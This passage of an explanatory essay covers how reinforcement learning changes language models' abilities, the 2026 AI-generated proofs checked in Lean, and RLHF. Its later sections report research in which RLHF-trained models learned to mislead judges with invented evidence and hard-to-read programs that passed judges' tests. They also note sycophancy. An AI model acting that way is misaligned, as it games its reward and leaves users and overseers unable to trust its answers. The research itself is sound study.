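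Other comparisons gave similar results. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters overtook its trained version and led by about nine points at 128 attempts. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, but failed on four that the starting model had solved.

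*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how both changes can happen at once. A base model might solve one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

The base model may have reached its correct answers by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. For five of the six problems they could judge, at least one solution used correct reasoning. Their printed example suggests that they may have been a little generous, but the coding results are harder to explain by guessing, because a program is very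 unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

The claim that training narrows a model's abilities has weaker support than the claim that it adds few new ones. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms, and three of them produced a pass@256 slightly above the base model's 69.1% on the new competition problems. All six also scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH500. Part of the narrowing occurs because the trained models' outputs vary less, but raising the temperature to compensate did not close the gap with the base model.

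The method can also detect when training widens the range of problems a model can solve. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained on solutions written by the larger DeepSeek-R1, and it solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. This training, called distillation, is next-token prediction on text from a stronger model. So in these experiments, imitating a stronger model widened the range of solvable problems, while reinforcement learning did not.

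### What counts as a new ability?

Wang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion using problems in four artificial algebraic systems. One system, based on the rotors of an Enigma machine, combines strings by adding the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and returning to A after Z. Combining A,C,Z with B,B,C therefore gives B,D,B. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% rose to a success rate of at least 12.5%, and the average success rate on those improved problems was 60%.

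Their explanation applies LeCun's formula to gains in accuracy. If a problem has five independent steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 70%, the probability rises to 0.7⁵, or about 0.168. Improvements to each step compound over a long solution, just as errors do. In the experiments, accuracy did fall roughly geometrically as the number of operations grew.

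Wang and colleagues write that the untrained model in this calculation would have no successes in 128 attempts, and that it gains a new ability when its success rate reaches 0.168. But with a success rate of p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ:

| Attempts | 30% accuracy per step | 70% accuracy per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.24% | 17% |
| 8 | 1.9% | 77% |
| 128 | 27% | nearly 100% |
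| 1,024 | 92% | nearly 100% |

The untrained model would solve the problem at least once in 128 attempts about 27% of the time. Someone who allowed 1,024 attempts would probably conclude that it already had the ability. The researchers' general threshold, which counts a model as incapable if its success rate is below 2.3%, has the same weakness. A model with a 2% success rate would succeed at least once in 128 attempts about 92% of the time.

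The improvement is real, since luck can't explain a rise from no successes in 128 attempts to an average of 60%. But the experiment can't establish that the solutions were absent from the base model, because any finite number of failures is compatible with a small chance of success. Yue and colleagues, who treat the base model as an upper limit, acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. Calling the base model an upper limit therefore makes sense only for a stated number of attempts.

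For long problems, the distinction matters much less in practice. A model that gets each of twenty steps right 30% of the time would need about 86 billion attempts for a 95% chance of solving the problem at least once. At 70% accuracy per step, it would need fewer than 4,000. Both models can solve the problem in principle, but the first would take impractically long.

A high pass@k also helps a user only if someone can recognise the correct answer among the k attempts. A programmer with a good set of tests can do this, so a base model that succeeds once in 256 attempts may be useful to her. But a patient given 256 different diagnoses doesn't benefit from one being right if he can't tell which it is. Without a verifier, the reliability of a single answer matters most, and RLVR clearly improves that on the kinds of problems used in training.

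Wang and colleagues also found that Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had already mastered, while the Qwen models declined much less. The declines happened because training maximises the average reward and does not protect any particular skill.

### Learning to combine steps

Multiplying the accuracies of individual steps doesn't account for the skill of combining them. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) focuses on that skill. A model first learned individual functions that change a string of letters, then practised applying one function to the result of another through reinforcement learning. It learned to handle combinations it had not practised, including longer ones. The ability also carried over to a different kind of task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced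 none of these results.

In a blog post with the same title, Yuan and colleagues add that reinforcement learning on the individual functions alone didn't teach the model to combine them. This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' results, where practice on single operations was enough. One possible reason is that the longer problems in Wang and colleagues' test repeat the same kind of operation, and the models may already have been able to carry a result from one step to the next. If a model can't do this, improving its individual steps won't help much.

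Most of the other evidence suggests that models need to practise combining skills. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models separately on each of two mathematical skills, for several such pairs. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but usually failed when a problem needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while practice on individual skills helped less with combined tasks. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 3 × 5 + 7 to reach 22. The models learned to solve problems with more numbers than those in training and to produce expressions with unfamiliar structures, though some deeply nested ones remained difficult.

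Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that a model can improve greatly without learning a new method. They taught three versions of a small model arithmetic with disguised numbers, using worked solutions that reasoned forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or a mixture of the two. Forward reasoning suits problems that ask for the result of a calculation, and backward reasoning suits those that ask for the starting number. All three versions scored about 80% before reinforcement learning on harder problems. During that training, the forward-only version levelled off at about 60% on the harder problems and the backward-only version at about 50%, but the version taught both methods reached at least 95%.

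Its solutions showed that it had learned which method to use for which problem. The other versions never developed the method they lacked. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also saw models get better at chaining steps, but they class this as improving an existing strategy, while Yuan and colleagues call it a new skill. Much of this disagreement is over what to call the improvement. A child who knows the multiplication table but gets lost in long multiplication still has something to learn, even if each step uses only facts she already knows.

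Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies found no new skills because they tested tasks on which the base model already did well. This is a fair objection to the MATH500 results, where Qwen2.5-7B had a pass@256 of 96% before training and could hardly improve. It is less convincing for the 821 competition problems, nearly a third of which the base model never solved. The model had plenty of room to improve on those problems, but RLVR produced almost no improvement at 256 attempts.

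### Problems that never earn a reward

Both sides agree that a problem contributes nothing to the update if every solution in its group is wrong. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that every reward then equals the group's average of zero, so all the advantages are zero. At a success rate of 0.0024, this happens to about 98% of groups of eight, so the model seldom learns from the problems that would teach it most.

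One remedy is to give credit for partial success. Sun, Cao and colleagues tested this in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), using puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build machines that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in it. In one family of puzzles, the machine has to accept every tape that contains a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

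Ordinary RLVR, which rewarded only programs that passed every test, made no progress. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first, but on its own it produced hardly any complete solutions. The researchers started with partial credit and then switched to the strict reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps after the switch. It then rose sharply, and the trained model solved all 100 test puzzles.

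This is the best evidence here that reinforcement learning can add an ability. Before training, the model solved no puzzles in 12,800 attempts. It would probably have solved at least one if its average success rate had been as high as 0.023%. During training, it received only test results, with no worked solutions. Still, the test puzzles were of the same type as the training puzzles. In separate tasks about bouncing balls, the trained models coped with harder versions and new combinations but mostly failed on problems that needed a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* likewise reports accuracy near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

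Another remedy is to train the model on examples before reinforcement learning. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models had to apply four string functions in a row, and direct reinforcement learning never reached 3% accuracy. After supervised training on composed examples, they scored about 40% on one set of problems and 48% on another. Reinforcement learning then raised these scores to about 50% and 61%. The examples accounted for most of the gain and made correct attempts common enough for reinforcement learning to improve accuracy further.

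Cai and colleagues use a curriculum that adjusts problem difficulty as the model improves. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 solutions per problem to find the limits of what the model could solve. They then trained it on a teacher model's solutions to 20 problems near those limits, and then with reinforcement learning on a suitable range of problems. Across five models and three benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed to solve a problem in 256 attempts, the trained models solved 226. Unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the trained models must also have failed on 38 that the base models had solved.

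The result does not show what reinforcement learning achieves by itself, because training on a teacher's solutions is a form of distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found to expand the range of problems a model can solve. An experiment with the same teacher solutions but no reinforcement learning would help separate the two effects. The baselines are also low. Qwen2.5-7B scored 17.7% on MATH500 at the first attempt in this study and 34.5% in Yue and colleagues' study, so some of the improvement may come from adapting to the test conditions.

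Training for much longer might also help. ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged reinforcement learning by Mingjie Liu and others, cited by Sun and colleagues, reported new abilities on letter-grid puzzles that the base model had done poorly on. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that both sides are right about different stages of training. In its account, early training concentrates on solutions that already work, which can narrow a model's range, while prolonged training can make rarer solutions more likely.

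The sudden jump in the Manufactoria experiment fits this account, since anyone who had stopped 400 steps after the switch would have reported a failure. Yue and colleagues' figures do not fit it, at least up to 450 steps, because pass@256 was still falling. More training can help only if the model occasionally produces correct solutions, or if practice on other problems makes them more likely.

RLVR can add abilities when the reward or the choice of problems gradually leads a model to solutions it almost never produced before. A few hundred steps of training with a plain reward for correct answers have mostly made models more reliable on problems they could already solve. None of the models in these experiments had more than 32 billion parameters. Companies rarely release the base models behind their strongest products, so outside researchers can't make the same comparison for those products.

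### Is the result still a next-token predictor?

A model trained with RLVR gives a probability for each possible next token, so it is still a language model in Shanahan's strict sense. But in the Moon example, RLVR would raise the probability of "Neil" above 90%, its share in the text. The model would then be worse at predicting what people wrote because it would be right more often than they were.

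"Next-token predictor" thus fairly describes how such a model was first trained and the form of its output, but it is misleading about what later training rewards. "Next-token generator" would be more accurate. The early training still matters because it largely determines which solutions appear often enough to be rewarded. It matters even more for questions that no program can check, such as why a war began, because RLVR can improve those answers only indirectly, through habits the model learned on problems that a program can check.

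## Mathematical results no person had written, and how they were checked

A verifier can also check a finished model's answers before anyone relies on them. In 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had settled several famous open questions in mathematics, and it backed many of the announcements with computer-checked proofs. As far as anyone knows, no person had written these proofs before, so they are direct evidence about whether a system trained on human text can be more correct than the people who wrote it.

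### One program proposes and another checks

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues that a language model alone guarantees nothing about the correctness of its answers. In 2024, he and his colleagues proposed a design called LLM-Modulo, which uses the model as a source of ideas and leaves the judging to other programs:

1. The model proposes a candidate, such as a plan for moving parcels between cities.
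2. Verifiers examine the candidate, for example by simulating whether each step of the plan is possible.
3. If a verifier rejects it, a controller adds the objections to the prompt and the model tries again.
4. The loop ends when every verifier that tests correctness accepts the candidate, or when time runs out.

If the verifiers never accept a wrong plan, the user never receives one, however unreliable the model is. A better model only makes the loop more likely to end, and to end sooner. Kambhampati doubts that the model can replace the verifier by checking its own work, since its verdict wouldn't be guaranteed correct either.

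Most verifiers sometimes accept a wrong answer. Suppose a share p of the model's answers is correct, and the verifier accepts all of those plus a share f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then

p / (p + (1 − p) · f)

| Share of wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are correct, if 1 attempt in 10 is | Accepted answers that are correct, if 1 attempt in 1,000 is |
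| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 36% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 69% | 2% |
| 1% | 92% | 9% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

If a reviewer accepts every correct proof and one in twenty wrong ones, 95% of the proofs he accepts will be correct when half of those submitted are. But if only one in a thousand submitted proofs is correct, 98% of those he accepts will be wrong. Attempts at harder problems are less often correct, so they need a stricter verifier.

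Mathematicians can get very close to the bottom row with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Someone states a theorem in Lean and supplies a proof, and a small program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. An author can also type "sorry" in place of a step or add new axioms, so a proof counts as complete only if it contains neither.

AlphaProof, the DeepMind system that Silver and Sutton use as an example, combines a language model with Lean and a search method from DeepMind's Go programs. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five human contestants solved. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days to find a solution, while contestants have nine hours for all six problems. The problem setters already had solutions,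 so AlphaProof's success did not show that such a system could settle an open question.

### Earlier claims of new results

In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Olson (2025) reported in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had found existing answers on the internet. Lean could not have prevented this mistake, because it checks whether a proof is valid, not whether it is new.

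The First Proof test avoided the problem by using ten questions experts had created for it. OpenAI published attempts at all of them. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* (February 2026), after hearing from experts, the company thought at least five attempts were likely correct, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

By May, an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946, and nine mathematicians had checked the proof. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model had not invented anything "fundamentally new" (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*). The Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought that people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. If she is right, this is another case in which the likely answer was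 wrong, but this model did not repeat it, unlike GPT-3 when it was asked about broken mirrors.

Specialists began to see the results as important in themselves. In August, OpenAI announced a batch that included a problem Henry Yuen had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) wrote that he felt the importance of these questions "in my bones".

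### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether their solutions always stay smooth is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The official description has four statements, and proving any one of them would settle the problem. Under statements A and B, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly, with no outside force, keeps moving smoothly forever. Under C and D, there is some smooth starting motion and smooth outside force for which no smooth solution lasts for all time. A and C concern infinite space, while B and D concern a space that repeats periodically.

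On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of statements C and D of the problem in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. In the solution, a smooth outside force sets a fluid at rest in motion, and the fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches long and thin. Its speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its total energy stays finite. The result does not settle whether this can happen without an outside force.

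OpenAI says it had been training a new model, more capable than its flagship GPT-6 Astra, since 28 August. It says that on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that others had solved two Millennium problems, it set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. Each agent was a copy of the model that could take actions, such as running code. The agents could message others in their group and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove A or B, and others C or D.

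About a hundred agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. The staff then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached its proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took 17 more hours to produce a Lean proof and check it.

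The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes, and the finished paper is 166 pages. At roughly 800 tokens per page, they wrote about a million tokens for every token in the paper. Temperature, voting and the other ways of getting better answers from a model's probabilities work on a far smaller scale.

OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. Mathematicians mostly accept the theorem because of the Lean proof, but they find the paper hard to read. In September, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink said in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that he didn't think anyone had completely verified it, "certainly not on the human side". NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, as saying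 that the paper "is not written for humans" and needs serious rewriting before it can teach the field much.

### The dispute over credit

The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort was about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. The Next Web reported that they had shown that a fluid without viscosity can break down under an outside force, and had published their results with Lean proofs. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Bubeck emphatically denied this, but also that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to theirs. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa first developed this approach, which mathematicians call forcing.

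OpenAI acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge solved the forced Euler problem first. It says none of its researchers or agents saw their work before the pair released it. It also says that anonymised data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians.

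Who deserves credit for the approach matters a good deal to the people involved, but less to the argument that plausibility limits how correct a model can be. Even if a hint had reached OpenAI, it would still have needed a proof. By OpenAI's account, Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the Euler problem but not Navier–Stokes, so a person or a model still had to produce the rest.

The dispute does show how much the result depended on people. Human mathematicians had developed the general method. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, divided up the statements, decided when to redirect the agents and passed ideas between groups. The European Mathematical Society noted in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) that OpenAI's own paper credits the result to mathematicians and AI models working together.

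### A correct theorem with an unchecked paper

To rely on the Lean proof, a mathematician has to check that the final theorem and the definitions it uses match the problem as the Clay Institute posed it, but she doesn't have to read the whole proof. This is much less to check than 166 pages of estimates. The notes to OpenAI's published code, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, describe the two theorems in two sentences.

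But the Lean proof does not show that those 166 pages are right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, explain why with an example from school algebra. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra this true statement with a false proof, which factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That product is −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted this corrected proof even though the original was wrong.

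Bastounis and colleagues describe the procedure as a loop much like Kambhampati's. The model starts from a theorem and a written proof, produces Lean code, and revises the code until Lean accepts it. Nothing in the loop checks whether the code follows the written proof. If the written proof contains a real error, the model can succeed only by departing from that proof.

They found two clear departures from the paper in the Navier–Stokes code. One estimate in the paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives by using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. Five extra derivatives are evidently enough for the final result, since Lean accepted it, but nobody has machine-checked the paper's sharper estimate. The other departure concerns the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region, where both the bound and the argument for it differ. The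 paper relies on a published theorem about certain integral operators, whereas the Lean proof needs only an easier fact about them.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. They do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they want referees to examine it as they would any other. OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

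They also argue that no program can faithfully translate every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities can require answers that no program can compute. People can still compare one paper with one body of code, as they did, though they found the work delicate and slow.

So by late 2026, mathematicians had very strong evidence that the theorem was true, but much weaker evidence that the published explanation was correct. The paper could still be plausible and contain mistakes. Readers want the paper for its ideas, so this is a serious limitation even if they never doubt the theorem.

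### Four thousand problems

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, sorted into 372 groups. It had tried about 4,000 problems, and it reported that nearly all the manuscripts came from one agent with one prompt, rather than the thousands of agents used for Navier–Stokes. Many of the results, but not all, had Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

If each group corresponds to one problem, the model produced something worth publishing on 372 of 4,000 problems, or 9.3%. Dividing 722 by 4,000 would count some problems more than once and give 18%. The rate of complete solutions may be lower than 9.3%, since Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes the release as "solutions and progress".

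The 9.3% is the ratio of published results to attempts, so it doesn't show how often the model's claimed proofs are correct. Suppose two models each solve 372 of the problems. On the other 3,628, the first reports that it has found no proof, and the second writes a confident false proof every time. Both score 9.3%, but the second misleads its users on about nine problems in ten. To tell them apart, we would need to know how many of the unsuccessful attempts ended in a claim of success.

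The ratio also doesn't measure how many of the published results are correct. Whether a result with a Lean proof is correct depends almost entirely on whether the formal statement matches the problem. For the others, it depends on how well OpenAI screened them. Suppose one attempt in ten produced a correct proof and the screening let through one in a hundred of the wrong ones. About 8% of the accepted proofs would then be wrong (see the table above). If the screening let through one in twenty of the wrong ones, 31% would be.

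The ratio shows that the model's success was not limited to one or two problems that happened to suit it. It also suggests that an enormous search isn't always necessary, although a single agent can still try many approaches and discard most of them. How impressive 9.3% is depends on how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems. Experts have tried and failed for decades to solve some open problems, while others are open mainly because few people have tried them. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland predicted to Scientific American in August that language models would keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems that people had avoided because of their reputation.

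### The claims of 26 October

Three weeks later, OpenAI announced three more results. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it called the manuscripts "raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

One of the results is a proof, in every dimension, of Sogge's local smoothing conjecture, which is about how waves spread. Mathematicians already knew that this would imply the Kakeya conjecture. That conjecture says that a set containing a line segment of length 1 in every direction must have the full dimension of the space around it, even though the set can have zero volume. People had proved the Kakeya conjecture for up to three dimensions. OpenAI published its manuscript immediately so that experts could start working through it.

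Another result is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true by some choice of values for its variables. According to the hypothesis, any method that always solves 3-SAT needs a running time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computer scientists widely believed this, and hundreds of papers depend on it. OpenAI's algorithm is supposed to be faster than exponential, though too slow to settle whether P equals NP.

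The algorithm also has a Lean proof, which again differs from the paper. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who formulated the hypothesis, took on the independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. Until reviewers reach a verdict on this result and the Kakeya proof, it is safest to treat both as claims, though the one with a Lean proof has stronger support.

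The remaining result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between subatomic particles. Another Millennium problem asks for a proof that the quantum version of the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object and has a mass gap, meaning its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI claimed to have proved existence, but not the mass gap. It gave its 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who at first kept it to themselves. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University and the claim's most persistent critic, noted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) that a group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on releases had called for immediate publication.

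The committee started with the Lean proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in early November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that they were checking whether its definitions and theorem matched the standard ones. On 10 November they said they were satisfied and released the proof's roughly one million lines of code. They also said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

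On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues released all the remaining material, marked as unassessed. They added that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work it built on. They also disclosed that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as a test of its claim was too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to devise stronger tests, which the construction passed. This is the best example so far of what people still have to check when a proof is verified in Lean. Lean had correctly accepted a proof, but the theorem was not quite the one OpenAI had announced.

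In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit raises another problem with the claim. The official description of the prize problem excludes what it calls weak existence, unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory. Mathematicians typically construct such a theory through a series of approximations. A weak existence proof shows that some of these approximations settle towards a limit, but not that it is the only limit. Similarly, in the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …, every other term gives a limit of 0, and the remaining terms give a limit of 1. Woit argues that OpenAI's proof shows only weak existence, and that it is therefore extremely misleading for OpenAI to describe the result as part of the Millennium problem. According to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, the paper acknowledges that it does not prove that the infinite-volume limit is unique.

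The committee's tests check whether the theory is Yang–Mills theory, not whether the proof meets the terms of the prize, so they don't settle this dispute. By the end of November, the formal theorem had passed review, but its relation to the prize problem was disputed and nobody had vouched for the long written proof. OpenAI's further claims, about the theory of quarks and a "completion of the Standard Model", had even less support. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit calls the committee's assessments of them "highly incomplete" and points out that the supposed completion has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles mass.

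Even so, he accepts that if a paper comes with a Lean proof of something new and important, it probably contains something worth finding. His contempt is mainly for long AI-written physics papers that no program has checked.

### What the proofs owe to next-token training

The argument that a model trained on human text cannot make discoveries is now very hard to defend as a claim about complete AI systems. The Navier–Stokes theorem alone is enough to refute it, even if most of the manuscripts from October turn out to be wrong. The Erdős result, and the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis if it stands, are even harder to reconcile with the argument, because the systems contradicted what most experts had written.

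These results all follow from axioms and methods that people had already published, so they do not address Silver and Sutton's point about facts that require a new observation.

We can learn much less about next-token training from these results, because OpenAI's systems also used post-training, tools, long searches and, in many cases, Lean. A strict follower of Kambhampati might give most of the credit to the verifier. In *A Discovery by Accident?*, vzocca takes a related view of the Erdős result, describing it as a product of "truth-blind generation".

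But a verifier can only reject bad proposals. Suppose a proof requires a hundred decisions, each with ten options that look equally reasonable. A system that chose blindly would need around 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, and using 10,000 agents would barely help. For the search to finish in 88 hours, the model must have favoured steps that led towards a proof. The Lean proof also came after the written one, so by OpenAI's account the agents had settled on an argument before a complete formal check could guide them. The mismatch that Bastounis and colleagues found makes it hard to say how good that argument was. GPT-6 Astra may have translated a sound proof loosely, or it may have repaired a faulty one.

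We also don't know how much of the model's judgement came from predicting text and how much from later training on correct answers. To help separate the two, researchers could give the base model the same tools, prompts and number of tokens, and count how many of the 4,000 problems it solved. Solving a fair number would suggest that much of the judgement came from predicting text, while solving almost none would suggest that the later training was essential.

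Most of the methods came from human text. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, thinks ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He expects the mass gap to take much longer because there is no comparable work to build on. Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at the University of the Witwatersrand, makes a similar point about quantum gravity. The Yang–Mills problem had a fixed target, a known strategy and a computer that could check the answer line by line. A quantum theory of gravity has none of these, and physicists would first have to choose the right principles.

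## Answers that cannot be checked at the time: human approval and forecasts

No program can check whether a physicist has chosen the right principles for quantum gravity, or whether a chatbot's legal advice is sound. To train models on such questions, developers can ask people which answers they prefer. They can also use questions that later events will settle, such as who will win an election.

### How training on ratings works

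RLHF, or training on people's ratings, usually has three stages:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person chooses the better one. Developers collect many such choices.
2. They train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is typically 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A's score is one point higher, people should prefer it 73% of the time.
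3. The original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more probable.

The last stage resembles RLVR, except that the reward is a prediction of what people will like. An answer can therefore earn a high reward by seeming right to a judge, which is a second sense of "plausible."

Suppose a share p of a model's answers is correct, and judges accept a share a of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones. The approval rate is then

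p · a + (1 − p) · f

Training can raise the approval rate by making more answers correct (raising p) or by making wrong answers more convincing (raising f). For example, if a model is right 70% of the time, and judges accept 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, its approval rate is 72%. If it becomes right only 65% of the time but judges now accept 60% of its wrong answers, its approval rate rises to 79.5%, so training would favour the second version.

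Ratings can train a model to give better answers than its raters could write, wherever the raters can recognise a better answer. Someone who can't solve a crossword clue, for example, may see at once that a suggested answer fits. Ratings become unreliable where a wrong answer looks as good to the raters as a right one.

### Better at convincing judges, but no better at the task

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve difficult problems, which had an average of 34 tests each.

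The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. One predicted how people had judged answers to this kind of question, and the other predicted users' preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They had too few ratings to do the same for programming. Since their judges tended to try only two or three simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

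They then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 students to judge the programs, and paid a bonus for correct verdicts. The judges had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and didn't know whether the work came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Reading, task-specific ratings | Reading, Chatbot Arena ratings | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Increase in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
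| Judges' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness hardly changed. With the task-specific ratings, judges ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

Training made the models' mistakes harder to notice. On the reading task, the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics. Their programs were harder to read, so judges had to rely on tests they wrote themselves. One program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but it often failed the first test a judge tried.

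The reading judges had three minutes for a passage that takes about fifteen minutes to read, so they could not have been thorough. More time would probably have reduced the effect. But people who rate chatbots online often spend even less time, and the judges had the same limit before and after training. The programming result is weaker evidence about human ratings, because the reward there came from a verifier that accepted too many wrong programs.

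When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled judges far less often. So the problem was caused by the gap between the reward and correctness, not by reinforcement learning itself. Both models had only about seven billion parameters, so we can't infer from these percentages how often current chatbots mislead people.

The researchers also tried to detect the errors with a probe, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. One possible reason for the difference is that the RLHF-trained model had no internal signal that its answers were wrong. Its training had rewarded convincing answers, and a model can produce those without distinguishing true ones from false ones.

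### Agreeing with the user

Raters also tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and researchers call a model's habit of giving such answers sycophancy. If a user believes that stress causes most stomach ulcers, a sycophantic model will agree, even if it would have answered a neutral question correctly.

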